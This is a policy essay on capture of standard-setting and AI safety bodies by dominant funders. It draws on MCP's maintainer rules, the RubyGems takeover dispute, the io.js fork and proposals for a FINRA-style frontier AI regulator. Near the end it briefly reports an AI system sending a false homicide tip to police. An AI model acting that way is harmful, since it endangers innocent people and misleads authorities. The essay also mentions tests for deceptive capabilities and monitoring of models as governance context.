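Karen Yeung, a law professor, and Patricia Shaw, who runs a consultancy, want something similar for Europe. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes their proposal to divide standards into two tracks. CEN, CENELEC and ETSI would keep writing standards that make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety. The Commission would preside over a more open process for standards that are politically contentious or affect many groups with conflicting interests, and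 would issue the results as "common specifications". The AI Act already allows the Commission to adopt these when standards are late or inadequate.

This would let a public authority make choices about discrimination and privacy, which is an advantage over leaving them to a private committee. But companies can lobby the Commission too, and it would need far more staff than the dozen officials who reviewed the drafts in 2025. People would also disagree about how to sort standards into tracks, because a test for bias is both a technical method and a political choice. Yeung and Shaw say the criteria need more work. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) warn more broadly that the EU has strong ways to intervene in standard-setting, but may damage the system's integrity and legitimacy by using them.

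The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. That puts little pressure on a company that benefits from delay, because the review can't happen until the standards are finished. If the Commission set a date after which it would start writing its own version, such a company would have a reason to settle.

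## Control that does not pass through votes

A consortium can balance its interest groups, cap each employer's seats and hear every appeal, and still depend on one member to get anything done. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical AI developer, has only one of 60 votes, but its engineers write the drafts and decide which code changes to accept, the shared accounts are in its name, and it pays 30% of the budget. The other members will find it hard to do anything Larkspur dislikes.

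### Writing the drafts

A company that can spare engineers to write the first draft has a head start. Weiss and Sirbu's *Technological Choice in Voluntary Standards Committees* (1990) found that standards committees were biased towards technologies backed by large companies that contributed heavily to the standards organization, according to Fiedler, Larrain and Prufer (2023). A contribution here is typically a document that proposes or argues for a technical solution.

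Fiedler and colleagues treat the result as indirect evidence that committees don't choose on quality alone. The evidence is only indirect because large companies may also develop better technology, and may write most about the proposals they have the most reason to believe in. Separating these explanations would require an independent measure of each technology's quality.

A 2011 study by Bekkers and colleagues comes closer to doing this. It looked at which patents companies declare essential to a standard, meaning that nobody can follow the standard without using them. A company's involvement in the standards process predicted these declarations better than the patent's technical merit did. But companies make the declarations themselves, so active participants may just know better what to claim.

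The simplest remedy is to pay for a second draft before the committee gets attached to the first. If a usable safety test takes two engineers six months, and each engineer costs $400,000 a year, a rival to Larkspur's draft would cost $400,000. A consortium with a budget of $10 million could afford that, at least for its most important tests. The second team would still be at a disadvantage if only Larkspur had trial results from a strong model, so the consortium should also require anyone who submits a draft to share the data behind it.

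### Who can say no at the Model Context Protocol

Engineers who can reject changes have more lasting power than those who write drafts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic donated to the Agentic AI Foundation, is a good example because its public governance rules are unusually clear about who makes the final decision. The foundation leaves technical decisions to a hierarchy of individuals set out in those rules.

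| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Accept a change to one component | The maintainers of that component |
| Change the specification | The core maintainers, by vote |
| Appoint or remove a maintainer | The core maintainers |
| Appoint or remove a core maintainer | The lead maintainers |
| Amend the governance rules | The lead maintainers propose, two-thirds of the core maintainers approve, and LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company, must agree |

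The two lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic and can veto any decision by the people below them. Delimarsky became a lead maintainer in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced that Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services had become a core maintainer. The announcement says the governance model was meant to keep any one person from becoming a bottleneck. Adding a second lead maintainer made MCP less dependent on one person, but it still depends just as much on Anthropic.

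The lead maintainers also belong to the core group, which has eight members. Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton work for Anthropic too, which gives the company at least four of the eight seats. Nick Cooper works for OpenAI. Amending the rules takes six votes, so Anthropic's four members can't do it alone, but the other four can't propose an amendment. If MCP capped each company at one-third of the seats, as Kubernetes does, Anthropic could have only two.

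MCP has no such cap because membership belongs to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. This limits Anthropic's control in one way, because Soria Parra would keep his veto if he left for a competitor, and Anthropic would have no right to name a replacement.

Replacing a lead maintainer who wants to stay is much harder. Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* says that the role is for life and that nobody can be promoted into it. If one lead maintainer leaves, the other chooses the successor. If both posts are empty, the core maintainers choose by majority vote within 30 days. They can also start a succession when a lead maintainer is unable to serve and can't give notice. A general clause allows people to be removed for breaking the code of conduct or no longer participating, but it doesn't specify who would apply it to a lead maintainer. No clause covers a lead maintainer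 who stays active and follows the code of conduct but keeps favoring an employer.

MCP's rules place some limits on its lead maintainers, who must explain their reasoning publicly and are supposed to step in only on contested governance questions or when the core maintainers can't agree. A small group with the final say can also keep a protocol simple, whereas a committee might accept every member's favorite feature. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has used the veto to its own advantage. But the comparison with Python in MCP's rules is out of date, because an elected council now governs Python. MCP could keep its lead maintainers and allow the core maintainers who work for other companies to overturn a veto by a three-quarters vote.

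### The fight over RubyGems

Maintainers can exercise little authority without access to the accounts where the code is kept. In 2025, a dispute over such access split the people who look after packages for the programming language Ruby.

Ruby developers share code in packages called gems. The RubyGems tool installs them, Bundler picks versions that work together, and the website RubyGems.org hosts them. Ruby Central, a US non-profit that began by running conferences, paid for the hosting. In 2021 it merged with Ruby Together, which the developer André Arko had founded to pay for maintenance of the tools. In *The RubyGems.org takeover*, Brockmeier (2025) found nothing in the merger agreement that gave Ruby Central control of the RubyGems and Bundler projects.

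Ruby Central therefore owned the website, while a group of volunteers and part-time contractors maintained the tools. The code for both was in one account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Five people, including Arko, had administrator rights to the account, but Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, did not.

Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) gives the most detailed timeline, based on access logs and interviews. Its author joined Ruby Central after the events, but he was reporting on his own organization.

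When the trouble started, Ruby Central already hadn't raised enough to cover its $1.4 million budget for 2025. It then lost $250,000 from Sidekiq, a company that sells software for Ruby, because Ruby Central had invited David Heinemeier Hansson to speak at its conference. Hansson created Ruby on Rails, a popular tool for building websites, and his political statements have made him divisive. Arko resigned as a paid adviser over the same invitation but kept a paid on-call job at RubyGems.org.

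In August, Arko offered to do the on-call work without pay in return for the website's access logs. Ruby Central refused because the logs contain personal data, though Arko says he wanted only information about companies. On August 25 he announced rv, a tool that could one day replace RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central's security engineer, Samuel Giddins, was leaving to work on it. The next day, Haught told colleagues that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal.

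On September 9, one of the five administrators, Hiroshi Shibata, made Haught an administrator at Haught's request. He also removed administrator rights from Arko, Giddins and a third maintainer, Martin Emde. After they protested, Ruby Central restored their rights but let Haught remain an administrator. Emde proposed written rules for the projects, and on September 17 several maintainers told Haught that Ruby Central's staff should not control the account at all.

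Ruby Central's board voted the next day to remove Arko's and Giddins's access. Haught did this with a GitHub setting he didn't fully understand, and it expelled four people from the account completely. One was David Rodríguez, Bundler's most active contributor, whom nobody had meant to expel. Other maintainers lost access or quit in protest. On September 19 one of them, Ellen Dash, made the dispute public and called it a "hostile takeover."

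Ruby Central says in *Source of Truth Update* (2025) that it acted to protect the website, because people who had left were no longer bound by contracts, yet their GitHub access also let them change the live service. Arko and others reply that Ruby Central could have copied the code to a new account and left the original alone. Ruby Central says a copy could never have been the official version while other people could still publish under the original names.

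Both sides are partly right. Ruby Central could have run its website from a copy of the code, with some effort, because it already decided which code the website used. It could not have done the same with Bundler, because developers everywhere install whatever is published under that name. The removals also didn't secure the website. About two weeks later, Arko found he still had access to its Amazon cloud account.

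On October 17, Ruby Central transferred the RubyGems and Bundler code to the team that develops the Ruby language, led by its creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto. Matsumoto's team promised "long-term stability and continuity," according to LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership*. Cureton writes in *Ruby Central Statement on RubyGems & Bundler* that Ruby Central kept the website and a share in managing the tools. Arko, Emde and Rodríguez say nobody consulted them.

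The transfer settled who looks after the code but did not end the dispute. In *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, Arko (2026) says that he owns the name Bundler and that Ruby Central was still threatening to sue him in July 2026.

### What is known about Shopify's part

Many people in the Ruby community blamed Shopify, an e-commerce company that relies heavily on Ruby. Some of its involvement is well documented. Shopify had committed $1 million to Ruby Central over four years, and one of its employees sat on Ruby Central's board and open-source committee. The access logs show that this employee removed some of the maintainers' permissions himself. Hansson is on Shopify's board.

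The central allegation is that Shopify threatened to withdraw its money unless Ruby Central took over the code and kept Arko out. It comes mainly from Drapper, a former Shopify employee, in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover*. Drapper spoke to about a dozen people involved, but the sources for this claim are anonymous. Rodríguez and Arko each say someone told them the removals were a condition of funding. This gives the allegation some support, although neither says he saw the demand himself.

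Ruby Central denies that any sponsor set a deadline or took part in the decision. Jean Boussier, who left Shopify after repeated friction with its chief executive, says two former colleagues told him the company never threatened to pull its funding. Boussier had little reason to protect Shopify, but his evidence is secondhand too.

Ruby Central's denial is hard to reconcile with an account by Freedom Dumlao, one of its directors. He wrote that the board had less than 24 hours to put controls in place or lose the funding that kept the service running, but he didn't name a sponsor. Ruby Central says the deadline was internal, but missing an internal deadline would not normally cost an organization its funding.

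Given Haught's message of August 26, Ruby Central would probably have cut Arko's access to the website anyway. The message doesn't explain why the board also took control of the tools, or why it had to do so within a day. Dumlao's account suggests that at least one director voted as he did because he feared losing money, whether or not anyone at Shopify had made a threat. Arko says Shopify then stopped sponsoring Ruby Central for nine months. That makes a simple exchange of money for control less likely, unless the deal collapsed when Ruby Central gave the code away.

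Ruby Central's finances got worse, and in April 2026 it said that it was in "real financial jeopardy" and had parted with its executive director and chief financial officer. Arko lists three sponsors for Ruby Central's new funding program. Two of them, Gusto and Thoughtbot, employ members of Ruby Central's five-person board. The third is Shopify, whose return Ruby Central welcomed in *Shopify Joins the Ruby Alliance*.

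### What leaves with the largest funder

If Shopify paid its $1 million in equal installments, it supplied $250,000 a year, or 18% of Ruby Central's 2025 budget. A funder of that size can have a lot of leverage when other funding is running out, as Ruby Central's grants were. Larkspur's share is larger, and the budget shows only part of it.

Suppose the safety consortium has a cash budget of $10 million. It spends $8 million on 32 staff and $2 million on rent, insurance and audits, which it can't cut quickly. Members also lend it nine maintainers, each costing $400,000 a year, and computing power worth $8 million.

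| Resource | Total | From Larkspur | Left if Larkspur leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Maintainers | $3.6 million (9 people) | $2 million (5 people) | $1.6 million (4 people) |
| Computing power | $8 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Total | $21.6 million | $11 million | $10.6 million |

Larkspur pays 30% of the budget but supplies 51% of the resources. If Larkspur leaves and nobody makes up the difference, the consortium has to cut 12 of its 32 staff. If testing each model takes $400,000 worth of computing power, the consortium can also test only five models a year instead of 20.

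The other 59 members could pay more than their current average fee of about $119,000. Replacing Larkspur's cash would raise the average to $169,000, and replacing everything would raise it to $305,000. Some members would leave at that price, which would raise the fee for those who stayed. Higher fees would not replace access to Larkspur's unreleased models.

Larkspur doesn't have to mention any of this, because any director who has seen the table will think of it before voting against Larkspur.

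### Making the threat smaller

Most of the remedies are meant to ensure that the consortium could survive Larkspur's departure. They work best together because each has gaps that the others cover.

**Neutral ownership.** The consortium, or a body like the Linux Foundation, should own the trademark, the internet addresses and the accounts. MCP belongs to LF Projects, so Anthropic can't take back the name if it loses an argument. But the legal owner doesn't necessarily hold the passwords. MCP's lead maintainers are administrators on all of its infrastructure, and at RubyGems one administrator quickly changed who was in charge. A consortium should have at least two administrators on its own payroll, and a written rule about who can remove whom. Who controls the neutral owner also matters. Ruby Central was a non-profit, but its directors choose their own successors, and the maintainers had no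 say in its decisions.

A member that has committed to three years of funding can't threaten to leave next month. This protection weakens as the term runs out, so an important vote just before renewal is unprotected. A better rule would require members to give 18 months' notice before they stop paying, whenever they decide to leave. The commitment should also be a contract. Sidekiq had only pledged $250,000 to Ruby Central, which had already included the money in its forecast when Sidekiq withdrew the pledge.

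A reserve of $5 million would replace Larkspur's cash for 20 months, long enough to find new members or shrink in an orderly way, but it would replace everything Larkspur supplies for less than six months. The organizations that most need a reserve have trouble building one. Ruby Central was planning to cut its monthly maintenance budget from $22,000 to $12,000 even before the board learned that Sidekiq's money was gone.

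**A ceiling on each funder's share.** Ruby Central's *Governance*, published in June 2026, says that the organization must never become "overly dependent on any single company" or funding source. It sets no threshold, so a violation would be hard to prove. If the ceiling is a share *c* of the budget and the other members pay *R* in total, one funder can pay at most *cR*/(1 − *c*). With a 20% ceiling and $7 million from the others, Larkspur could pay at most $1.75 million.

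The ceiling would cost the consortium $1.25 million a year. The consortium could still accept this money into the reserve, where daily operations wouldn't depend on it. A ceiling on cash alone would also miss the larger problem, because Larkspur could stay under 20% and still supply most of the computing power. The ceiling should count lent staff and equipment at a fair price, and treat companies with close financial ties as one funder.

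**Staff on the consortium's payroll.** If the consortium hired all nine maintainers, at a cost of $3.6 million a year, Larkspur could no longer reassign five of them or decide their bonuses. The maintainers would still know that a good part of their salary came from Larkspur, and some might hope to work there later. An employer's control over engineers also has limits. The RubyGems maintainers who walked out had all been receiving money from Ruby Central.

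Charging for a service can reduce dependence on gifts, because each of many small customers has less leverage than one large donor. Most public package registries, the sites that host shared code, survive on computing credits from a handful of sponsors and the work of very small teams, according to *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026) from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. Downloads grow by 30% to 50% a year while funding stays flat. In September 2026, the companies on OpenSSF's board said they intended to help pay for registries as customers, though this is still only a statement of intent. A safety body would also face problems that a package registry doesn't, because its obvious customers are the developers it tests.

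### Leaving with the code

Smaller members can also threaten to leave. If the software has an open-source license, they can fork it, which means copying the code and continuing without the dominant contributor. The best-known successful fork is io.js, which was copied from Node.js, software that runs JavaScript programs on servers.

Joyent controlled Node.js and owned its trademark. Code changes fell steadily during 2014, and some leading contributors were unhappy that one company was in charge, according to InfoQ's *Node.js and io.js Merge Under the Node Foundation* (2015). Late that year Fedor Indutny, a longtime core team member, forked Node.js to create io.js. *Io.js* (2014), an essay whose author had shown drafts to the fork's technical committee, said the team hoped to merge with Node.js one day.

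The fork released its first version in January 2015, and by May its technical committee had voted to join a new foundation for Node.js. In June the Linux Foundation's *Node.js Foundation Advances Community Collaboration, Announces New Members and Ratified Technical Governance* (2015) announced that the two projects would merge under that foundation. Joyent became one of its six Platinum members, which included IBM and Microsoft. The merged project used the fork's code base and kept the name Node.js.

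Joyent gave up sole control within months of the first release, but the fork may not have been the only cause. Mikeal Rogers, an io.js organizer, said in Free Software Magazine's *Interview with Mikeal Rogers* that the group had argued for a neutral foundation before the fork, and that some of them were already working with Joyent through an advisory board. The fork probably made those talks more urgent. Joyent still owned the Node.js trademark when the Node.js Foundation (2015) announced the first merged release in September, and the foundation used it with permission.

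Although Joyent had the name, the threat was credible because the engineers who knew the code best had left and users could switch without changing much.

Ruby's former maintainers also had the expertise, but they have found it harder to replace RubyGems.org. Their rival service, gem.coop, copies every gem from the original site in real time because authors publish there. It now also lets people publish gems directly. Money is part of the difficulty. *Coming soon* (Perham, 2026) describes a fellowship run with gem.coop that gave eight maintainers between $2,500 and $20,000 each. Mike Perham, who created Sidekiq, provided the $100,000. Even if the fellowship reaches its goal of raising another $150,000 for 2027, he will be supplying 40% of the money, so the new program has the same weakness of concentrated funding as the organization its founders left.

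A threat to fork MCP would be more credible. The license allows a fork, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose products are among those that would have to switch, could agree on a new version among themselves. This may restrain Anthropic's lead maintainers more than any governance rule does. Smaller companies couldn't make the same threat, because few tool makers would support a version that the most popular AI products ignored.

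Forking is a much weaker threat in AI safety. Suppose the universities in Larkspur's consortium get tired of a lenient test and start a stricter one. They can copy the test program if its license permits, but they won't have Larkspur's agreement to submit its models before release, or the computing power to run the test. If a law or contract refers to the original standard, passing the new one has no legal effect. Formal standards bodies also usually hold the copyright in their texts, so the universities might have to write their own from scratch.

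Users of Node.js could choose the better version, but a developer decides whether to take a safety test and will usually prefer one it expects to pass. So Larkspur may gain more from the possibility of a fork than its critics do. If the consortium adopts a strict test, Larkspur can leave with its five maintainers, start a lenient rival and invite other developers to join. Collabora's decision to concentrate on its own version of LibreOffice shows that a project's largest contributor can be the one that leaves.

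The universities' threat would be stronger if someone other than the developers decided which test counted. A government could accept results only from tests that meet a minimum standard, or large customers could refuse to buy models that had passed only the lenient one. The consortium could also require members to agree, when they join, to give any qualified tester the same access for a year after a split. Larkspur would probably resist this, so the other members should ask for it at the start, while Larkspur still needs them to make the test credible.

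## Safety bodies paid for by the companies they judge

Larkspur, the hypothetical AI developer, can leave a consortium whose safety tests it dislikes. A US brokerage firm that dislikes its industry's rules must still belong to the industry's self-regulatory organization, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), or give up most of its business.

The firms that FINRA judges also pay for it. Several 2026 proposals for regulating frontier AI copied this arrangement, but the version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning leaves out the government agency that supervises FINRA.

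### How FINRA works

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists the key features of such a body as compulsory membership, industry funding, and a supervising agency that can direct or veto its actions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

FINRA drafts rules with help from people who know the business, and the SEC approves them. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. Approved rules bind every firm with the force of law. FINRA's staff enforce them, and a firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, horse racing and the power grid.

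FINRA's board had 12 public governors and 10 industry governors in July 2026, by Thomas's count. The public governors are independent, meaning they have no material business tie to the companies FINRA oversees. An industry governor must have a current or recent association with one of those companies.

The argument for copying this in AI is mainly about expertise. Developers know their own models better than any agency does, and a private body can pay enough to hire people who understand them. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. He admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary regulator the same freedom to set pay, but says it never has.

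### How the supervisor dropped out of the plan

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and in June Google published a framework with the same structure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed with an essay on July 14. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that developers would submit their models up to thirty days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first, and later required to deploy a model in the United States. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the new regulator would have reported to the SEC.

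The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. According to 李, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had opposed it, and the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

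The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in talks before September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to coordinate. By late September their plan had become the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify auditors. Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. By early December 2026 the founders had not announced a launch or published rules on seats, votes or funding.

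On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a second internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of each company's board. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the executive order, both signed this voluntary version. Amodei also signed, but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

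### Electing the industry's governors

Thomas designed his board for a body with a government supervisor, but the founders of the Standards Authority could adopt most of it anyway.

He would have member developers jointly elect the industry governors instead of giving each developer a seat. A governor who needs other companies' votes is less free to push a rule that helps only their own employer. The board also stays small as more developers join.

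Whether elections protect smaller developers depends on the voting method, which Thomas doesn't specify. Suppose nine developers fill five seats. If each can vote for five candidates, five large developers that agree on a list will win every seat. If each has only one vote, any two that back the same candidate are sure to elect that candidate, because the other seven votes can't give five rivals two votes each.

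Thomas accepts that each founder may need its own seat for a transitional period, with elections starting once membership reaches a set number. This is probably realistic, but temporary privileges can last. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight founding Platinum members, for example, are still the only members in their tier. If the founders of a safety body also decide who qualifies for membership, they can keep membership too low to trigger elections.

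In Thomas's design the supervisor makes that decision. He would start with any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. He says only a handful of models on the market had reached that threshold by July. Elections might therefore not happen for some time, even with an honest supervisor. The threshold also measures the size of the training run instead of what the model can do, so a developer with very efficient methods could build a dangerous model and remain outside. Thomas acknowledges this and wants the supervisor to eventually replace the threshold with a capability test.

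### A majority of two or three

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors by two or three. The choice between two and three matters more than one might expect. If every governor votes and an ordinary majority decides, a united industry needs this much help from the independent governors:

| Independent governors | Industry governors | Votes needed to pass a rule | Independents the industry needs to pass a rule | Independents the industry needs to block a rule |
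|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

If independent governors outnumber industry governors by two, a single independent who sides with the industry can stop any rule. This is a serious weakness if developers may release whatever they like until a rule forbids it. If the lead is three, the industry needs two independents to block a rule. The same lead is also safer on a small board, where there are fewer independents for the industry to win over.

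The industry won't always be united. Thomas points out that complying with a particular rule costs some developers more than others, so one of them will usually gain from strict enforcement. But collective capture is most likely on the rules they agree on, such as keeping failed tests secret.

These sums also hold only if the independent governors stay independent. Nguyen and colleagues report a concern about "composition drift," in which public members' conflicts of interest change and gradually move the board away from public priorities. FINRA's definition covers material business relationships. In AI, a professor could meet that definition when appointed and later come to rely on a developer for computing power or access to models. A governor might also hope to get a job at a developer.

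Experts without ties to AI companies may be hard to find, judging by the Standards Authority's list of possible leaders. 李 reports that one candidate for scientific adviser is Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's AI testing center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Some people on the list had not yet been formally approached, and an adviser doesn't need to meet the same standard as a governor. But under a definition like FINRA's, Christiano probably couldn't serve as an independent governor while he was on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

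Thomas would give governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them, to protect them from the president, who can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But the removal rule could expose them to the industry. If removal takes a simple majority, five industry governors could remove an independent governor with the votes of two of the other six independents. Also requiring a majority of the other independent governors would prevent this.

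### Can the industry reject its own overseers?

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor. The candidate would need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors, and the supervisor could then veto the choice. Thomas thinks this is the most reliable way to find independent governors whom the industry respects.

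The appointment process gives the industry a veto over its own overseers. On a board with five industry governors, any three of them can reject every candidate. They can't appoint an ally, because the independent governors control the nominations and have their own veto. In terms of voting power, the industry has complete power to prevent an appointment but very little power to initiate one.

The harm from this depends on what happens to empty seats. Suppose the board has seven independent and five industry governors, and everyone serves five years. About three independent governors will leave in the first two years. If the industry governors reject all the nominees to replace them, industry will have a majority of five to four without adding any governors.

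Letting departing governors stay until the board approves a successor would prevent this, but then the industry could keep a favorite in office by rejecting every replacement. Limiting the number of rejections would be safer. The industry governors could turn down two nominees for each seat, for example, and the third would need only the independent governors' approval. Companies could still keep out a person they found impossible to work with, but they couldn't leave the seat empty.

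A limit on rejections would not help a candidate who is never nominated. If the nominating committee expects the industry to reject a researcher who has harshly criticized developers, it may not nominate them, and the industry's influence will not appear in any voting record. Reappointment also gives the industry influence, because a governor who wants a second term needs the votes of people whose companies they have spent five years judging. Single terms, perhaps of six or seven years, would remove the pressure to please those voters.

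The first independent governors can't be chosen this way, since there are no sitting ones to approve them. Thomas suggests that Congress either name them in the law or set up a selection committee that includes the industry, the supervisor, civil society and politicians. The Standards Authority has neither a law nor a supervisor, so its founders will have to decide how much say to give others in choosing the first governors.

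### A levy on computing power

A body that relies on fees from a few developers has to worry that one of them might withdraw. Thomas would avoid this by charging companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on computing. The body would set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval.

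Suppose the body needs $300 million a year. If three founders split the cost equally, each pays $100 million, and the body loses that much if any of them withdraws. If the levy instead applies to $300 billion of computing spending, the rate is 0.1%. A developer that spends $30 billion bears about $30 million of the cost, and it can reduce that only by buying less computing power. Foreign developers and companies that run open models on US machines also contribute.

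The levy would work less neatly than this because some of the biggest sellers of computing power also have a stake in frontier models. Google builds its own, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested in developers. A developer that trains models in its own data centers may buy little computing power, so the law would have to put a value on what companies supply to themselves. Otherwise the levy would favor the largest companies over startups that rent.

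These problems look solvable, and the levy is probably the strongest part of Thomas's design. It stops companies from threatening to withhold funding, without relying on anyone's good behavior. But it can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model, and a private body has no power to impose a levy.

### Why a good board may not be enough

Nguyen and two colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, do not think board seats can make an industry-funded safety body independent. They compare such a body to the agencies that rate bonds. Nguyen has worked on AI at the US National Security Agency, and co-author Tabassi has done so at NIST, the US standards agency.

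A company that issues a bond normally pays an agency to rate it, and investors rely on the rating. The agency knows that if its rating is strict, the issuer could take its next bond to a competitor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues say that paying for ratings this way undermined public trust.

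The comparison with rating agencies is weaker for a single compulsory regulator such as FINRA, because brokerage firms can't switch to a more lenient one. It is much stronger for the auditors that the Standards Authority plans to certify. If developers can choose among certified auditors and pay them directly, each auditor will have the same reason to be lenient that rating agencies have. The outside auditors in the White House accord would be in the same position. A safety body could fix this by assigning auditors to developers at random and paying them from a common fund.

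Nguyen and colleagues want to divide the work among separate institutions with separate funding:

| Work | Who should do it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A process that AI companies' money cannot influence | Neutral sources outside the industry |
| Build shared testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons | AI companies |
| Test the models | Public-interest institutions, for example the research organization RAND working with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Less clearly specified |

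They say using such testers would provide what "board composition alone has never delivered." Developers would also sign multiyear agreements tying their funding to access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either.

Thomas separates the work less. One organization would write and enforce the rules, though different staff would design the tests and audit the developers. Member companies would also lend employees to the committees that draft the rules. A developer would presumably keep paying those employees, so the loans would conflict with a ban on industry funding for specifications, even if no developer gave the organization money directly.

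Both arrangements have drawbacks. People who write specifications without running tests may require things that nobody can measure, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled. But when the same organization writes a standard and applies it, it can use a high pass rate to hide a weak standard. Separating the two jobs is worth some inconvenience, as long as the testers send their results to the people who write the specifications.

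Writing specifications independently should be affordable. Twenty engineers at Thomas's figure of $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, far less than large-scale testing. Finding neutral funders may be harder than raising enough money. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion. The fund would therefore have a large financial interest in how regulators treated Anthropic, even though its grants might look like ordinary charity.

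Applied literally, the rule against industry money would forbid Thomas's levy, since much of the money would come from AI companies' spending on computing. But a company gets little influence from a payment it can't withhold. The levy would therefore serve the rule's purpose, and it might be more dependable than grants or annual appropriations from Congress.

### FINRA without the SEC

Several arguments for FINRA's structure depend on the SEC and the law behind it, so they don't apply to the Standards Authority as its founders currently plan it.

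| With a law and a supervisor, in Thomas's design | Without them |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer must follow the rules | Developers can stay out or leave |
| The supervisor decides which developers are covered | The body sets the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation |
| If the body misses a deadline for writing a rule, the supervisor can write it | The rule may never exist |
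| The supervisor can veto a new governor | The body's own choice is final |
| Developers can appeal to the supervisor and then to a court | The body hears any appeals itself |
| The supervisor can punish the body for failing to enforce its rules | Members would have to do this themselves |
| A compulsory levy pays the bills | Members pay voluntarily |

The missing deadline may do the most damage. Thomas argues that a self-regulatory organization without outside pressure serves its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stopping. The power grid's regulator can order its industry body to propose a standard, but according to Thomas it can't impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. The SEC, by contrast, can change rules directly. He would give an AI supervisor both powers, so that developers would write rules themselves to avoid having the government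 do it. The Standards Authority has no law to satisfy, so its members could stop even earlier.

Some of the argument for a private body still holds. It can hire expensive engineers, move faster than an agency, and benefit from rivals' interest in scrutinizing one another. It would also be harder for a president to control, which is one of Thomas's main reasons for wanting a private board. Its founders could give independent governors a strong majority, and would have more need to, because nobody outside the body could correct the board's mistakes.

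The government can still frighten developers without formally supervising them. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, then lifted the restrictions after informal negotiations. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the White House announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional," as VandeHei and Allen recount. These episodes give companies a reason to regulate themselves, but companies can't learn from them what rules would be good enough.

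Thomas proposes a partial substitute that would not have to wait for Congress. The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, and the Commerce Department's testing center could approve the standards they wrote. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to developers that complied. This would restore outside approval of the rules and give developers that want government contracts a reason to stay. A developer that didn't sell to the government could still ignore the agreement.

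### Developers without a vote

Some people in the industry worry that the Standards Authority will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models, who might struggle to take part in writing its standards. The plan to leave many of them out of the first round of evaluations addresses only part of this concern. It spares them the cost of the tests for now, but if their models later cross the threshold, they may have to pass tests that their largest competitors designed without them.

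Thomas's design has a milder version of this problem. He wants membership to include startups that develop new frontier models, and argues that taking part would cost them very little compared with training one. But companies that deploy open models would have to follow the supervisor's rules without participating in the body, and foreign developers would have to comply without a vote. He defends excluding foreign companies because their staff couldn't get security clearance for the most sensitive tests. That argument doesn't apply to a small American developer just below the threshold. Such developers could jointly elect one governor, giving them a voice without letting them outvote the companies that face the tests.

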